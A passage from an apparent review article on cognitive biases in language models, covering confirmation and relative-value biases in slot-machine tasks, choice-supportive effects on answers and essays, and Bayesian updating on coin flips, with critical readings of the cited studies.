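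On half of the 40 visits, Schubert and colleagues told the model that someone else was playing, and it only saw the results. They write in the main text that they ignored these visits in this analysis, and in the appendix that they did not fit separate learning rates to them. If the fit skipped these visits, it left out half of the results the model had seen. If it included them, some of the machines it counted as the model's choices were chosen by another player.

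### What a single trial does to the two values

Suppose both machines start with a value of 0 and the model plays H. The confirming rate is 0.4 and the disconfirming rate is 0.1, which are made-up numbers of a plausible size. The last column of the table shows a learner that uses a rate of 0.25 for every update.

| H (played) | E (not played) | New value of H | New value of E | Lead of H over E | Lead with one rate |
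|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | Would have lost | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wins | Would have won | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loses | Would have lost | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loses | Would have won | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

In the first row, both results confirm the choice. H gains 0.4 and E loses 0.4, so each half of the pattern contributes equally to the gap. In the last row, both results count against the choice, but E moves only 0.2 ahead of H.

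The middle rows are more surprising. When both machines give the same result, the trial provides no evidence about which is better, yet H still gains a lead of 0.3. If the machines pay out independently, they give the same result in 58 per cent of trials in each of these casinos.

The four leads follow a simple formula, where r is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

lead of H = (α_CON − α_DIS) + ½ · (α_CON + α_DIS) · (r_H − r_E)

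The first term is a fixed bonus for the machine that the model played, regardless of what either machine paid. The second term is what an even-handed learner would compute. On the first trial, confirmation bias is therefore indistinguishable from even-handed learning plus perseveration. The two accounts make different predictions only later, as the values move away from zero, which is why omitting perseveration matters. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) gives another reason for caution, reporting that this kind of fit produces a confirmation bias even for choices made by a Bayesian learner.

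### Models that follow the last round's winner

Some models that receive full feedback follow the most recent payoff rather than repeat their earlier choices. Horowitz and Plonsky showed GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both options' payoffs after each of 100 choices. In one task, each round was equally likely to pay 6 for Option A and nothing for Option B, or nothing for A and 9 for B. When the researchers presented the task as a running chat, both models always picked whichever option had paid in the previous round. When each prompt listed the full history instead, they did so 87 or 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for people.

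A player that learns little from disconfirming outcomes would often stay with its choice after seeing the other option win. These models switched immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the confirmation bias in Claude-1.2. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because Horowitz and Plonsky did not estimate learning rates, and the studies used different models and payoffs.

In a companion task, B gave 8 points whenever A gave 6, and otherwise both gave nothing. B's average advantage was smaller than in the first task, at 1 point instead of 1.5, but B never did worse than A. With the full history in each prompt, Gemini chose B 96 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the first task. People showed a similar difference, choosing B 91 per cent of the time compared with 65 per cent. How often an option gave fewer points than the other apparently mattered more than its average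 payoff.

### Choosing a machine that had a worse neighbour

That comparison can mislead a player when an option is later paired with a different one. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested this in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payoffs in the pairs were 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. Individual payoffs varied by only about a dollar.

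In the learning phase, the model chose five times within each pair and was shown what both machines paid after each choice. In the transfer test, it chose once between every possible pair of the eight machines and received no further results, though the prompt still contained the complete list from the learning phase. A model that had tracked dollars would choose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one, while a model that had tracked only relative value, or how each machine compared with the other in its pair, would choose the 18-dollar machine because it had been the better of its pair.

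The researchers ran four models 30 times each. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B learned the original pairs poorly, so the analysis covers only GPT-4-Turbo, which was right 99 per cent of the time by the end of the learning phase, and Llama-2-70B, which was right 82 per cent. The researchers then varied the prompt. The table gives the share of correct choices in tests that paired the better machine from one original pair with a higher-paying machine that had been the worse of another. The 3-dollar columns average three such tests.

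| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo, 3-dollar gap | GPT-4-Turbo, 15-dollar gap | Llama-2-70B, 3-dollar gap | Llama-2-70B, 15-dollar gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Rate feelings about each machine first | 26% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Estimate each machine's payoff first | 92% | 100% | 84% | 97% |
| Comparison stated in each line | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Each result on its own line | 82% | 100% | 49% | 87% |

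With the baseline prompt, GPT-4-Turbo usually chose the lower-paying machine when the gap was 3 dollars, but rarely did so when the gap was 15 dollars. Llama-2-70B performed close to chance on the small gaps.

The bias became much stronger in both models when each line also stated how many dollars more or less one machine had delivered than the other. With this addition, Llama-2-70B chose an 18-dollar machine over a 33-dollar one in 24 of 30 runs. Asking for an estimate of each payoff before the choice nearly removed the bias. A similar instruction had reduced but not eliminated the bias in people. Putting every result on its own line, without numbering the rounds, nearly removed the bias in GPT-4-Turbo but had little effect on Llama-2-70B.

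The prompts did not include which machine the model had chosen in earlier rounds, so Hayes and colleagues rule out a habit of repeating past choices as the cause. Such a habit is hard to rule out in people.

### Relative value across five tasks

The same researchers, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, later tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer GPT-4 preview, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B on five tasks taken from human studies in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran each combination of model, task and prompt 30 times, for 1,200 runs in total. One of the two prompts listed the results neutrally, and the other added comparisons.

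The researchers measured how often a model chose the machine with the higher relative value in the transfer test, and compared this with the rate for a player who always maximizes dollars. In a longer version of the eight-machine task, that player's rate was 62.5 per cent, while the models averaged 72 per cent with the neutral prompt and 93 per cent with the comparisons. Across the five tasks, this bias toward relative value was significant in two with the neutral prompt and in four with the comparisons. The remaining task could not have revealed the bias because the machine with the higher relative value was never the wrong choice.

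The GPT-4 preview was the most accurate model in the transfer test, but it also had the strongest relative value bias. In an extra version with only two pairs, it correctly chose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one only once in 57 attempts. A larger or more accurate model is therefore not necessarily less biased in this way. The bias can also appear without human-feedback training. Gemma-7B, a base model from Google, chose the machine with the higher relative value 61 per cent of the time with the neutral prompt and 91 per cent with the comparisons. The change was also visible in its hidden layers.

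In another task, the machine that paid more most of the time could still pay less on average. In one pair, the first machine paid 27 dollars four times in five and 12 dollars otherwise, an average of 24, while the second always paid 26 (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, an earlier version of the study). As people sometimes do, the language models tended to favour the machine in a pair that usually paid more, even when it paid less on average.

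To describe the bias, Hayes and colleagues changed what goes into the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learner does not update on the payoff x itself, but on a mixture:

v(x) = (1 − ω) · x_ABS + ω · x_REL

Here x_ABS is the payoff's position on a scale from 0, the lowest payoff seen so far in any pair, to 1, the highest. x_REL is its position among only the current trial's payoffs, so in a pair the better result counts as 1 and the worse as 0. The weight ω sets how much x_REL matters.

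The average payoffs of the eight machines run from 15 to 36 dollars. An 18-dollar machine paired with a 15-dollar one has an x_ABS of 3/21, or 0.14, and an x_REL of 1. A 21-dollar machine paired with a 24-dollar one has an x_ABS of 0.29 and an x_REL of 0. The learner prefers the 18-dollar machine to the 21-dollar one, despite the 3-dollar gap, once ω exceeds 0.125. The threshold is 0.22 for a 6-dollar gap and 0.42 for a 15-dollar gap. The average fitted ω was 0.11 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons. These averages cover all tasks and models, so they match the thresholds only roughly, but they show why a modest ω can reverse small differences without reversing large ones.

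The fits also included confirming and disconfirming learning rates, which averaged 0.49 and 0.16 with the neutral prompt and 0.51 and 0.18 when the prompt stated the comparisons. Stating the comparisons more than doubled the weight on relative value but barely changed these rates, which suggests that the two biases are separate.

In one of the tasks, however, confirmation bias can produce the same choices as tracking relative value. One pair of machines won 10 and 40 per cent of the time and the other won 60 and 90 per cent, the same probabilities that Schubert and colleagues used. A learner with the average learning rates from the neutral prompt, always playing the better machine of each pair, would overweight wins on the 40 per cent machine because they confirm its choices. Its estimate for that machine would settle at about 0.68. It would underweight wins on the 60 per cent machine because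 they count against its choices, and that estimate would settle at about 0.32. In a transfer test between these two machines, the learner would therefore prefer the worse one, even without relative encoding. Models without relative encoding also fit this task better. Schubert and colleagues had no transfer test, so we cannot tell from their results whether Claude-1.2 also tracked relative value.

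### Added information and a changed comparison

Showing the other machine's result gives the model more evidence and also places a second number beside the first. Either change could explain the fall in regret from 0.07 to 0.02, because the full-feedback casinos differed from the partial-feedback ones in both respects.

The prompts in the relative-value experiments isolate the second effect. They include a line comparing the two payoffs, such as a statement that 19 dollars is 4 more than 15, which the model could calculate itself. In the five-task study, this line still raised average accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent in the learning phase, where each machine was always paired with the same other machine. It lowered accuracy from 77 to 73 per cent in the transfer test, where the machines appeared in new combinations.

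The transfer tests all used models from 2024 or earlier. The closest evidence for newer models comes from a task without learning, in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how winning or losing up to £12 would feel on a scale from −50 to 50. Eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses when each amount had its own prompt. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about 50 and large losses at about −26.

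The researchers then put all the amounts into one prompt for two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5. The ratings became almost proportional to the money. GPT-5-nano no longer responded more strongly to gains than to losses, and Kimi K2.5 now responded slightly more strongly to losses.

Comparison therefore made these ratings reflect the amounts more faithfully, but made the slot-machine choices less faithful. This is probably because the rating prompt presented every amount alongside the whole range, while the slot-machine prompt presented each payoff alongside only one other. The asymmetry between gains and losses also largely disappeared when Marks and Vollberg had the models choose between a sure amount and a gamble, a choice that always presents several amounts together.

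## Experiments that change who made the choice

Showing the other machine's payoff gave Claude-1.2 more information about the machines. In their third task, Schubert and colleagues instead varied who played, so some lines in the list of results described the model's plays and others described someone else's. A win is equally good evidence about a machine whoever pulled the lever, so an unbiased learner would treat both kinds of line the same.

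Other researchers have since varied who produced an answer, essay, selection decision or argument. These experiments differ in what the prompt attributes to the model, and not all of them measure learning.

### A second player in the casino

Lines about the model's own plays used "you played" and "earned", followed by the number of points, while lines about the other player used "someone else played" and "received" instead.

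Claude-1.2 went through 12 casinos in each of 24 runs. In six of the casinos, it made all 40 choices itself. The other six mixed 40 free trials, on which the model chose, with 40 forced trials, on which the prompt reported another player's result, in random order. Feedback was partial throughout. The machines had the same chances of winning as in the second task, high in half of the casinos and low in the rest.

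The model used the other player's results. Its regret on the last trial was 0.02 in the mixed casinos and 0.07 in the casinos where it could learn only from its own plays. In the matching human experiment, people's regret on the last trial of the mixed casinos was 0.07.

The researchers then compared two learning models. Both had separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors on free trials, but on forced trials one had a single rate and the other had two. On free trials, the fitted rates were 0.36 for positive errors and 0.08 for negative ones. The model with a single rate for forced trials had the higher average posterior probability, at 0.78. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry disappears when the prompt doesn't imply that the language model made the choice, as Chambon and colleagues had found in people.

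The difference would matter for a machine that wins one point on 40 per cent of plays and loses one point on the rest, for an average of −0.2 points per play. A learner with the free-trial rates would eventually value the machine at about +0.5, while a learner with one rate would correctly value it at about −0.2.

The rates also varied between tasks. The same model's rate for positive errors was 0.86 in the first casino task and 0.36 here, although both prompts described the plays as the model's own.

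### Whether the other player made the difference

The figure of 0.78 is weaker evidence for equal weighting than it may appear. Each run has 240 free choices in the mixed casinos, so the BIC penalty for one extra learning rate is ln(240), or about 5.5 points. For the two models to have equal BICs, the choices must be about 15 times as probable under the more complex model. If the extra rate did not improve the fit at all, the simpler model would have a posterior probability of 0.94. A small or moderate asymmetry on forced trials could therefore go undetected.

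Even if the forced-trial rates were truly equal, the extra parameter would improve the fit slightly by chance, lowering the expected average to roughly 0.89. The observed average of 0.78 is lower still, which suggests that in some runs the model did learn differently from the other player's wins and losses.

The comparison also left out the most relevant alternative, a model with the same two rates for every trial, whoever played. Both models that Schubert and colleagues fitted allow free and forced trials to differ. The result therefore shows which model better describes forced trials, but does not directly test whether it matters who played.

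Several other things changed along with the player:

- The model's own points counted towards its total, whereas the prompt said that it could only see the other player's rewards. A loss by someone else cost it nothing.
- The verb changed from "earned" to "received". The forced trials in the second task had used "earned" for both players, but the researchers did not fit separate rates to those trials.
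- The other player used both machines equally often, while the model could concentrate on its favourite. The two sets of results therefore gave different information about the machines.

A habit of repeating past choices could also produce the whole pattern. A player with this habit often stays with a machine after a loss, so a fit that ignores the habit will underestimate the learning rate for losses. The habit concerns the player's own choices, so it would not distort the rate for someone else's plays in the same way. The estimated rates could then be unequal on free trials and equal on forced trials even if the player learned equally from every result.

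Schubert and colleagues analyzed casinos with high and low payout rates together, so their single learning rate for forced trials could also hide an asymmetry by averaging over two different patterns. In *Flexibly biased learning rates in social learning*, Witt, Palminteri and Wu (2025) had 97 people choose between two mining sites, using either their own results or another miner's reviews. Participants whose choices were better described by a two-rate model gave more weight to good outcomes when learning alone, whether rewards were common or rare. When learning from reviews, they did so only when rewards were rare.

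Only Claude-1.2 was tested on this task. The seven other models that showed an optimism bias were tested only on the first task, which had no other player.

### An answer that the model can or cannot see

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested ownership with two-choice questions instead of slot machines. For example, they asked a model whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3 and recorded its choice. They then asked again in a new prompt that included the first question and let the model change its answer.

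The second prompt varied in three ways: whether the model's first answer was shown or replaced with "xx"; whether another language model's answer agreed, disagreed or was also replaced with "xx"; and how accurate this adviser was said to be, from 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 100 per cent. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

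A language model carries nothing over between prompts, so the researchers could record its initial confidence in its choice and then remove all trace of that choice, which is impossible with people. They calculated confidence from the scores the model gave to the two answer letters, rescaling those scores so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible on a separate set of 40,000 questions.

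On average, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. The table breaks this down by type of advice. Its last column compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal Bayesian observer, which starts from the same initial confidence and trusts the adviser's stated accuracy. The 12 per cent figure is calculated from the other rates and the overall average.

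| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Confidence relative to the Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | About 12% | 0.00 |
| None | Visible | 0% | +0.21 |
| Agrees | Hidden | Nearly 0% | +0.05 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0% | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 39.2% | +0.09 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of showing the model its own answer. This adds no evidence, because the model's initial confidence already reflects whatever information it has about the city. Its confidence still rose well above the benchmark, and it never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias.

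### Copying, information in the prompt and another model's answer

To test whether the model simply copies the visible answer without reconsidering the question, the researchers used a task that Gemma performs perfectly, picking the even number out of two. In some prompts they replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this wrong answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it must have processed the question as well as the answer. But it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, so the visible answer had a strong influence even when it was obviously false.

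Another possible explanation is that models rely more on information in the prompt than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained both the answer and the facts needed to check it. Gemma changed its mind in 17.2 per cent of cases when its answer was visible and 33.2 per cent when it was hidden. This gap of 16 points is close to the 19 points in the original experiment, so most of the bias remained. The main text reports no significant difference between the two effects, but a caption in the supplement describes the new one as significantly smaller.

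In the third control, the second prompt described the first answer as coming from another language model of similar size. Whether the answer was visible no longer made much difference. Gemma changed it in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and in 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

Gemma gave extra weight to its own answer and almost none to a second model's, which is the reverse of what the evidence would justify. A second model's answer would be new information, so it should raise confidence at least a little, whereas Gemma's own answer should not.

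The control prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning may have made Gemma discount the other model's answer. Attaching the same warning to an answer labelled as Gemma's own would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the label.

### Too much weight on disagreement

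The same experiments showed a second departure from Bayes' rule. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

For example, suppose the model is 75 per cent confident in an answer and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. The correct new confidence is

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

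The first answer is still more likely to be correct. But a fall 2.58 times as large would take the model's confidence to about 0.27, and the model would switch answers. If the same adviser agreed, confidence should rise to 0.875, and a rise 1.1 times as large would take it to about 0.89.

Gemma's choices also show that it gave too much weight to advice when its first answer was hidden. An ideal observer should keep its first answer whenever its confidence in that answer is higher than the adviser's accuracy. Advice that is 50 per cent accurate is no better than a coin flip and should have no effect, but Gemma usually kept a hidden answer after such advice only if its initial confidence had been above about 0.77. For accuracies of 60 and 70 per cent, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96.

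Making the first answer visible did not remove this sensitivity. With the average boost from seeing the answer subtracted, opposing advice still had twice the correct effect. In Gemma 3 12B, the boost outweighed this sensitivity, so the last row of the table shows slight overconfidence.

The balance differed in other models. Without advice, GPT-4o changed a visible answer only 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.2 per cent for a hidden one. When the adviser disagreed, it changed visible answers 83.8 per cent of the time and hidden ones 87.9 per cent, so seeing its own answer made little difference in that case. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.44 times as far as it should have, and the ratio for the larger Gemma 3 27B was 3.40. OpenAI's o1-preview also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones, 18.1 per cent compared with 42.6 per cent, but the researchers had no access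 to its answer probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice sensibly, changing its answer more often when the adviser agreed. Kumaran and colleagues do not report the test with another model's answer for any of these four.

### Essays written by choice or on instruction

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the model had been free to choose, whereas the experiments above varied whether it had made the choice. The design comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view in the essay, especially if they believe they wrote it voluntarily.

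GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control, and then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. The instructions described the rating as an unrelated task and asked the model to rely on its broad knowledge instead of the essay. In a first study with 150 runs, the model still gave much higher ratings after a positive essay and much lower ones after a negative essay.

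The second study had 900 runs. Half of the prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. The other half told the model it could choose freely, but added that the researchers already had plenty of one kind of essay and that the other kind would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
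| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when the model was ordered to write them and 2.32 when it was given a choice. About three-quarters of the shift thus occurred without a choice. Measured against the matching control, offering a choice added a similar amount in each direction, 0.29 for positive essays and 0.27 for negative ones.

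Better arguments did not explain the difference. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that the team replicated the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

In their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lehr and colleagues interpret the choice effect as a functional analogue of human selfhood. They accept that positive text in a prompt tends to produce positive text later, but argue that this process should not depend on whether the model had a choice.

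Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) rejected this argument in the same journal, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that everything a language model produces depends on the text in its context window, including any effect of the words about free choice, so the influence of context is not a competing explanation that could be ruled out in favor of selfhood. They also found that essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote them.

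Lehr and colleagues say in their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and explicitly denied that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

Cummins and colleagues changed who wrote the essay, whereas Lehr and colleagues kept the same author and changed whether it could choose which essay to write. If an essay shifts the ratings no matter who wrote it, that can explain the large shift under orders, but not the extra shift when the model had a choice. Explaining the extra shift still doesn't require anything like a self, because the free-choice prompt also contained a polite request and a reason for preferring one essay, and these words alone might have changed the later ratings. A prompt that gave the same reason along with an order would test this.

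### Adding "by you" to a decision

A much smaller change of wording also had an effect. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used one language model to choose between two candidates and another to evaluate them. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics. The second model explained what the neutral characteristics implied about each candidate, and GPT-4o scored how favourable these explanations were, from −5 to 5.

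When the prompt used the words "was chosen" for a candidate, the chosen candidate scored 2.3 on average and the rejected one −1.6, a gap of 3.9 points. When the words were "was chosen by you", the averages were 3.5 and −2.3, a gap of 5.8 points. Among 284 people with university backgrounds, who made the choice themselves, the gap was about 4.3 points.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the gap within each wording but did not report a test of the difference between the two wordings. The increase from 2.3 to 3.5 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This assumes that the spreads they list as standard errors are actually standard deviations across 50 runs, the only reading that makes sense of their test statistics. If the spreads were standard errors, the increase could be due to chance.

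The evaluating model had no stake in the decision and was falsely told that it had made the choice. The experiment therefore shows that the wording can produce the bias even when the model did not make the choice. It does not show that "you" has a stronger effect than another name would, because the original wording left out who had chosen.

In another experiment, Zhuang and colleagues had 17 models choose between pairs of options in a conversation and then recall which features belonged to which option. Most assigned good features more accurately to the option they had chosen than to the one they had rejected. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant bias, and the GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option. A general tendency to assign features to the chosen option, whether good or bad, would explain the GPT models' errors better than a bias towards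 defending the choice.

### A counter-argument labelled as the model's own

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more likely to change an answer when reminded that they had written the argument against it. If models simply defended their own answers, this reminder should have made them less likely to change.

The researchers first instructed each of seven models to argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If its answer was correct, they showed it the argument and asked again. One version of the prompt presented the argument without naming an author, and the other added a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question.

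| Model | Abandoned the right answer, no author named | Abandoned it, argument labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The label increased the change-of-mind rate in every model, by 7.1 points on average. The effects were smallest in Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate was already near the maximum, and in Gemma-4-26B.

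The note was true but misleading because it omitted that the researchers had ordered the model to argue for that answer. A reader would reasonably conclude that the model had once reached a different answer on its own, which would be a reason for doubt. Some of the extra changes may therefore be a sensible response to the prompt. Nikeghbal and colleagues also tested arguments written by other models, but without naming an author, so their results cannot show whether a model's own name persuades it more than another model's name would.

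### What the prompts attributed to the model

| Study | Attributed to the model | Was this true? | Compared with | Effect of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Plays on a slot machine | Yes | Plays by someone else | Unequal learning from wins and losses |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Its first answer | Yes | The same answer, credited to another model | Fewer changes of answer |
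| Lehr and colleagues | A free choice of essay | Doubtful, as the prompt favoured one side | An order to write it | Larger shift in ratings |
| Zhuang and colleagues | A choice between candidates | No | The same choice with no owner | More favourable view of the chosen candidate |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | An argument for a wrong answer | Yes, but written to order | The same argument with no author | More changes of answer |

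Kumaran's and Nikeghbal's results are consistent if models give more weight to statements labeled as their own. Attribution made answers more stable in one study, where the label was on the first answer, and less stable in the other, where it was on a counter-argument. The result with "chosen by you" fits the same explanation.

This account covers how much weight a model gives a statement, but it doesn't explain why a model would learn more from its own wins than from its own losses. Among the five studies, only Schubert and colleagues measured learning from wins and losses, and they tested only Claude-1.2 on the task with a second player. The account also doesn't explain where the effect comes from. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from human writing, in which people often defend their own decisions.

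### Why only one study finds a confirmation bias

Claude-1.2 learned little from results that counted against its choice of machine, while Gemma reacted too strongly to advice that contradicted its answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models show no confirmation bias, at least under the conditions tested. Several differences between the experiments help explain why the conclusions conflict.

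Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before and after a single piece of advice, so they could separate the effect of the advice from the confidence boost of seeing an answer. Schubert and colleagues had only a series of choices, and their learning rule has no separate term for such a boost. In the full-feedback task, a higher learning rate for confirming results has the same effect on the first trial as a fixed bonus for the machine just played. A model that only favours its own past choice could therefore show a choice-supportive bias in one analysis and a confirmation bias in the other.

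Kumaran and colleagues also had little chance of detecting extra weight on supporting advice when the model could see its answer, because its confidence was mostly above 0.9 and could hardly rise further, as they acknowledge. They rely instead on the prompts that hid the answer, where supporting advice had about the right effect. But in those prompts the model had no record of which option it had chosen, so they could not reveal any confirmation bias that depends on knowing one's choice.

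Neither point explains why Gemma overreacted to disagreement. The type of evidence probably matters, because an adviser explicitly contradicts the model, whereas a loss on a slot machine is a chance outcome that is common even on the better machine. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too willing to defer to others, but they note that simple deference would also make models overreact to agreement, which they did not find.

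The models also differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors matters most. Researchers could separate the factors in a single experiment by asking one model to estimate each machine's chance of paying out before and after every result, showing the model its own choice in some prompts and hiding it in others.

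## Comparisons of reported probabilities with Bayes' rule

In the casino tasks, researchers had to infer the model's beliefs from its choices, so they could mistake a habit of repeating past choices for a low learning rate for losses. Coin-flip experiments avoid this problem because the model only reads a list of outcomes, without making choices or earning rewards. Researchers directly measure the probability it assigns to the next outcome and compare it with the probability given by Bayes' rule.

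Coin flips can show whether a model counts evidence correctly, but not whether it gives good news extra weight, because heads is no better for the model than tails. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) also raises the possibility that a reported probability is a superficial output, only weakly linked to the computations behind the model's choices.

### Reading a belief from the next word

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, in base and chat versions. The prompts stopped just before the result of a flip, as in "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The researchers measured a model's belief by taking the probabilities it gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word and rescaling them to add up to one. For example, if a model gave 0.30 to "heads" and 0.10 to "tails",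 its belief in heads would be 0.75.

Before seeing any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, largely regardless of the stated figure. The chat models followed the stated bias somewhat better, mainly when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed on heads.

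Listing actual flips had a much larger effect. Just three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even after 100 flips they did not match it completely. Larger models were not more accurate, and in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest model was often less accurate than the smaller ones.

### Updates with a fading memory

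To examine single updates, Gupta and colleagues used a sequence of 100 flips in which the coin changed halfway, from 75 per cent heads to 25 per cent. They compared the model's probability after each flip with a Bayesian learner that keeps a count of heads, h, and a count of tails, t:

h ← γ · h + 1 after heads, or γ · h after tails

t ← γ · t + 1 after tails, or γ · t after heads

probability of heads = h / (h + t)

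The discount factor γ shrinks both counts before each new flip, so older flips gradually lose influence when γ is below 1. When γ = 1, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating with a Beta prior.

Suppose a learner believes a coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads, as firmly as if it had seen seven heads and three tails. The coin then lands tails three times. The strength of the starting belief is invented for this example, but the two discounts below 1 are the fitted values for the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

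| Tails so far | No fading (γ = 1) | Base model (γ = 0.88) | Chat model (γ = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

In the first column, one flip of tails changes the counts from 7 and 3 to 7 and 4, so the probability of heads falls to 7/11, or 0.64. In the last column, the counts first shrink to about 3.3 and 1.4, so the same flip lowers the probability much more.

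Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most errors come from poor starting beliefs. Their fitted discounts support this conclusion for only some of the models. After many flips, h + t settles at 1/(1 − γ), and the rule becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1 − γ. This rate is 0.12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a memory of about eight flips, and 0.53 for the chat version, a memory of less than two. A Bayesian who assumed the coin's bias was fixed would have a learning rate of about 0.01 by the hundredth flip.

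Some forgetting of earlier flips was useful here because the coin changed. For a coin that switches once in this way, a constant discount of about 0.89 gives the smallest expected squared error. The fitted values for Llama-3.1-8B (0.88), Phi-2 (0.88) and the chat version of Mistral-7B (0.91) are close to that. The other five models had values from 0.31 to 0.69, which means they forgot much faster than was optimal. Chat training lowered the value for Llama and Gemma but raised it for Mistral.

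*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found the same kind of forgetting with dice rolls and continuous quantities whose hidden parameters shifted over time. Such forgetting would also produce the strong influence of recent outcomes that Horowitz and Plonsky saw in repeated choices. But the rule shrinks both counts by the same factor, so these fits could not have shown whether a model learned faster from one outcome than from the other.

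### How much a list of flips is worth

An estimate of 0.5 for the probability of heads should change much more over the next few coin flips if it is based on two flips than if it is based on 64. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this difference in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion weights. They showed each model a set of flips, then 16 more, and estimated how strongly its final answer depended on the share of heads in each set. If the first set has 64 flips, a Bayesian would give it four times as much weight as the second. A model that gives it less than that is treating it as fewer than 64 flips.

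When the prompt listed all 64 flips, they carried the weight of 20 to 53 flips, depending on the model and the question. When the prompt gave only the totals, which contain the same information, the weight ranged from 9 to 151 flips. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Giving the 64 flips a weight of only 20 would nearly triple the learning rate for the next flip, from 0.015 to 0.043.

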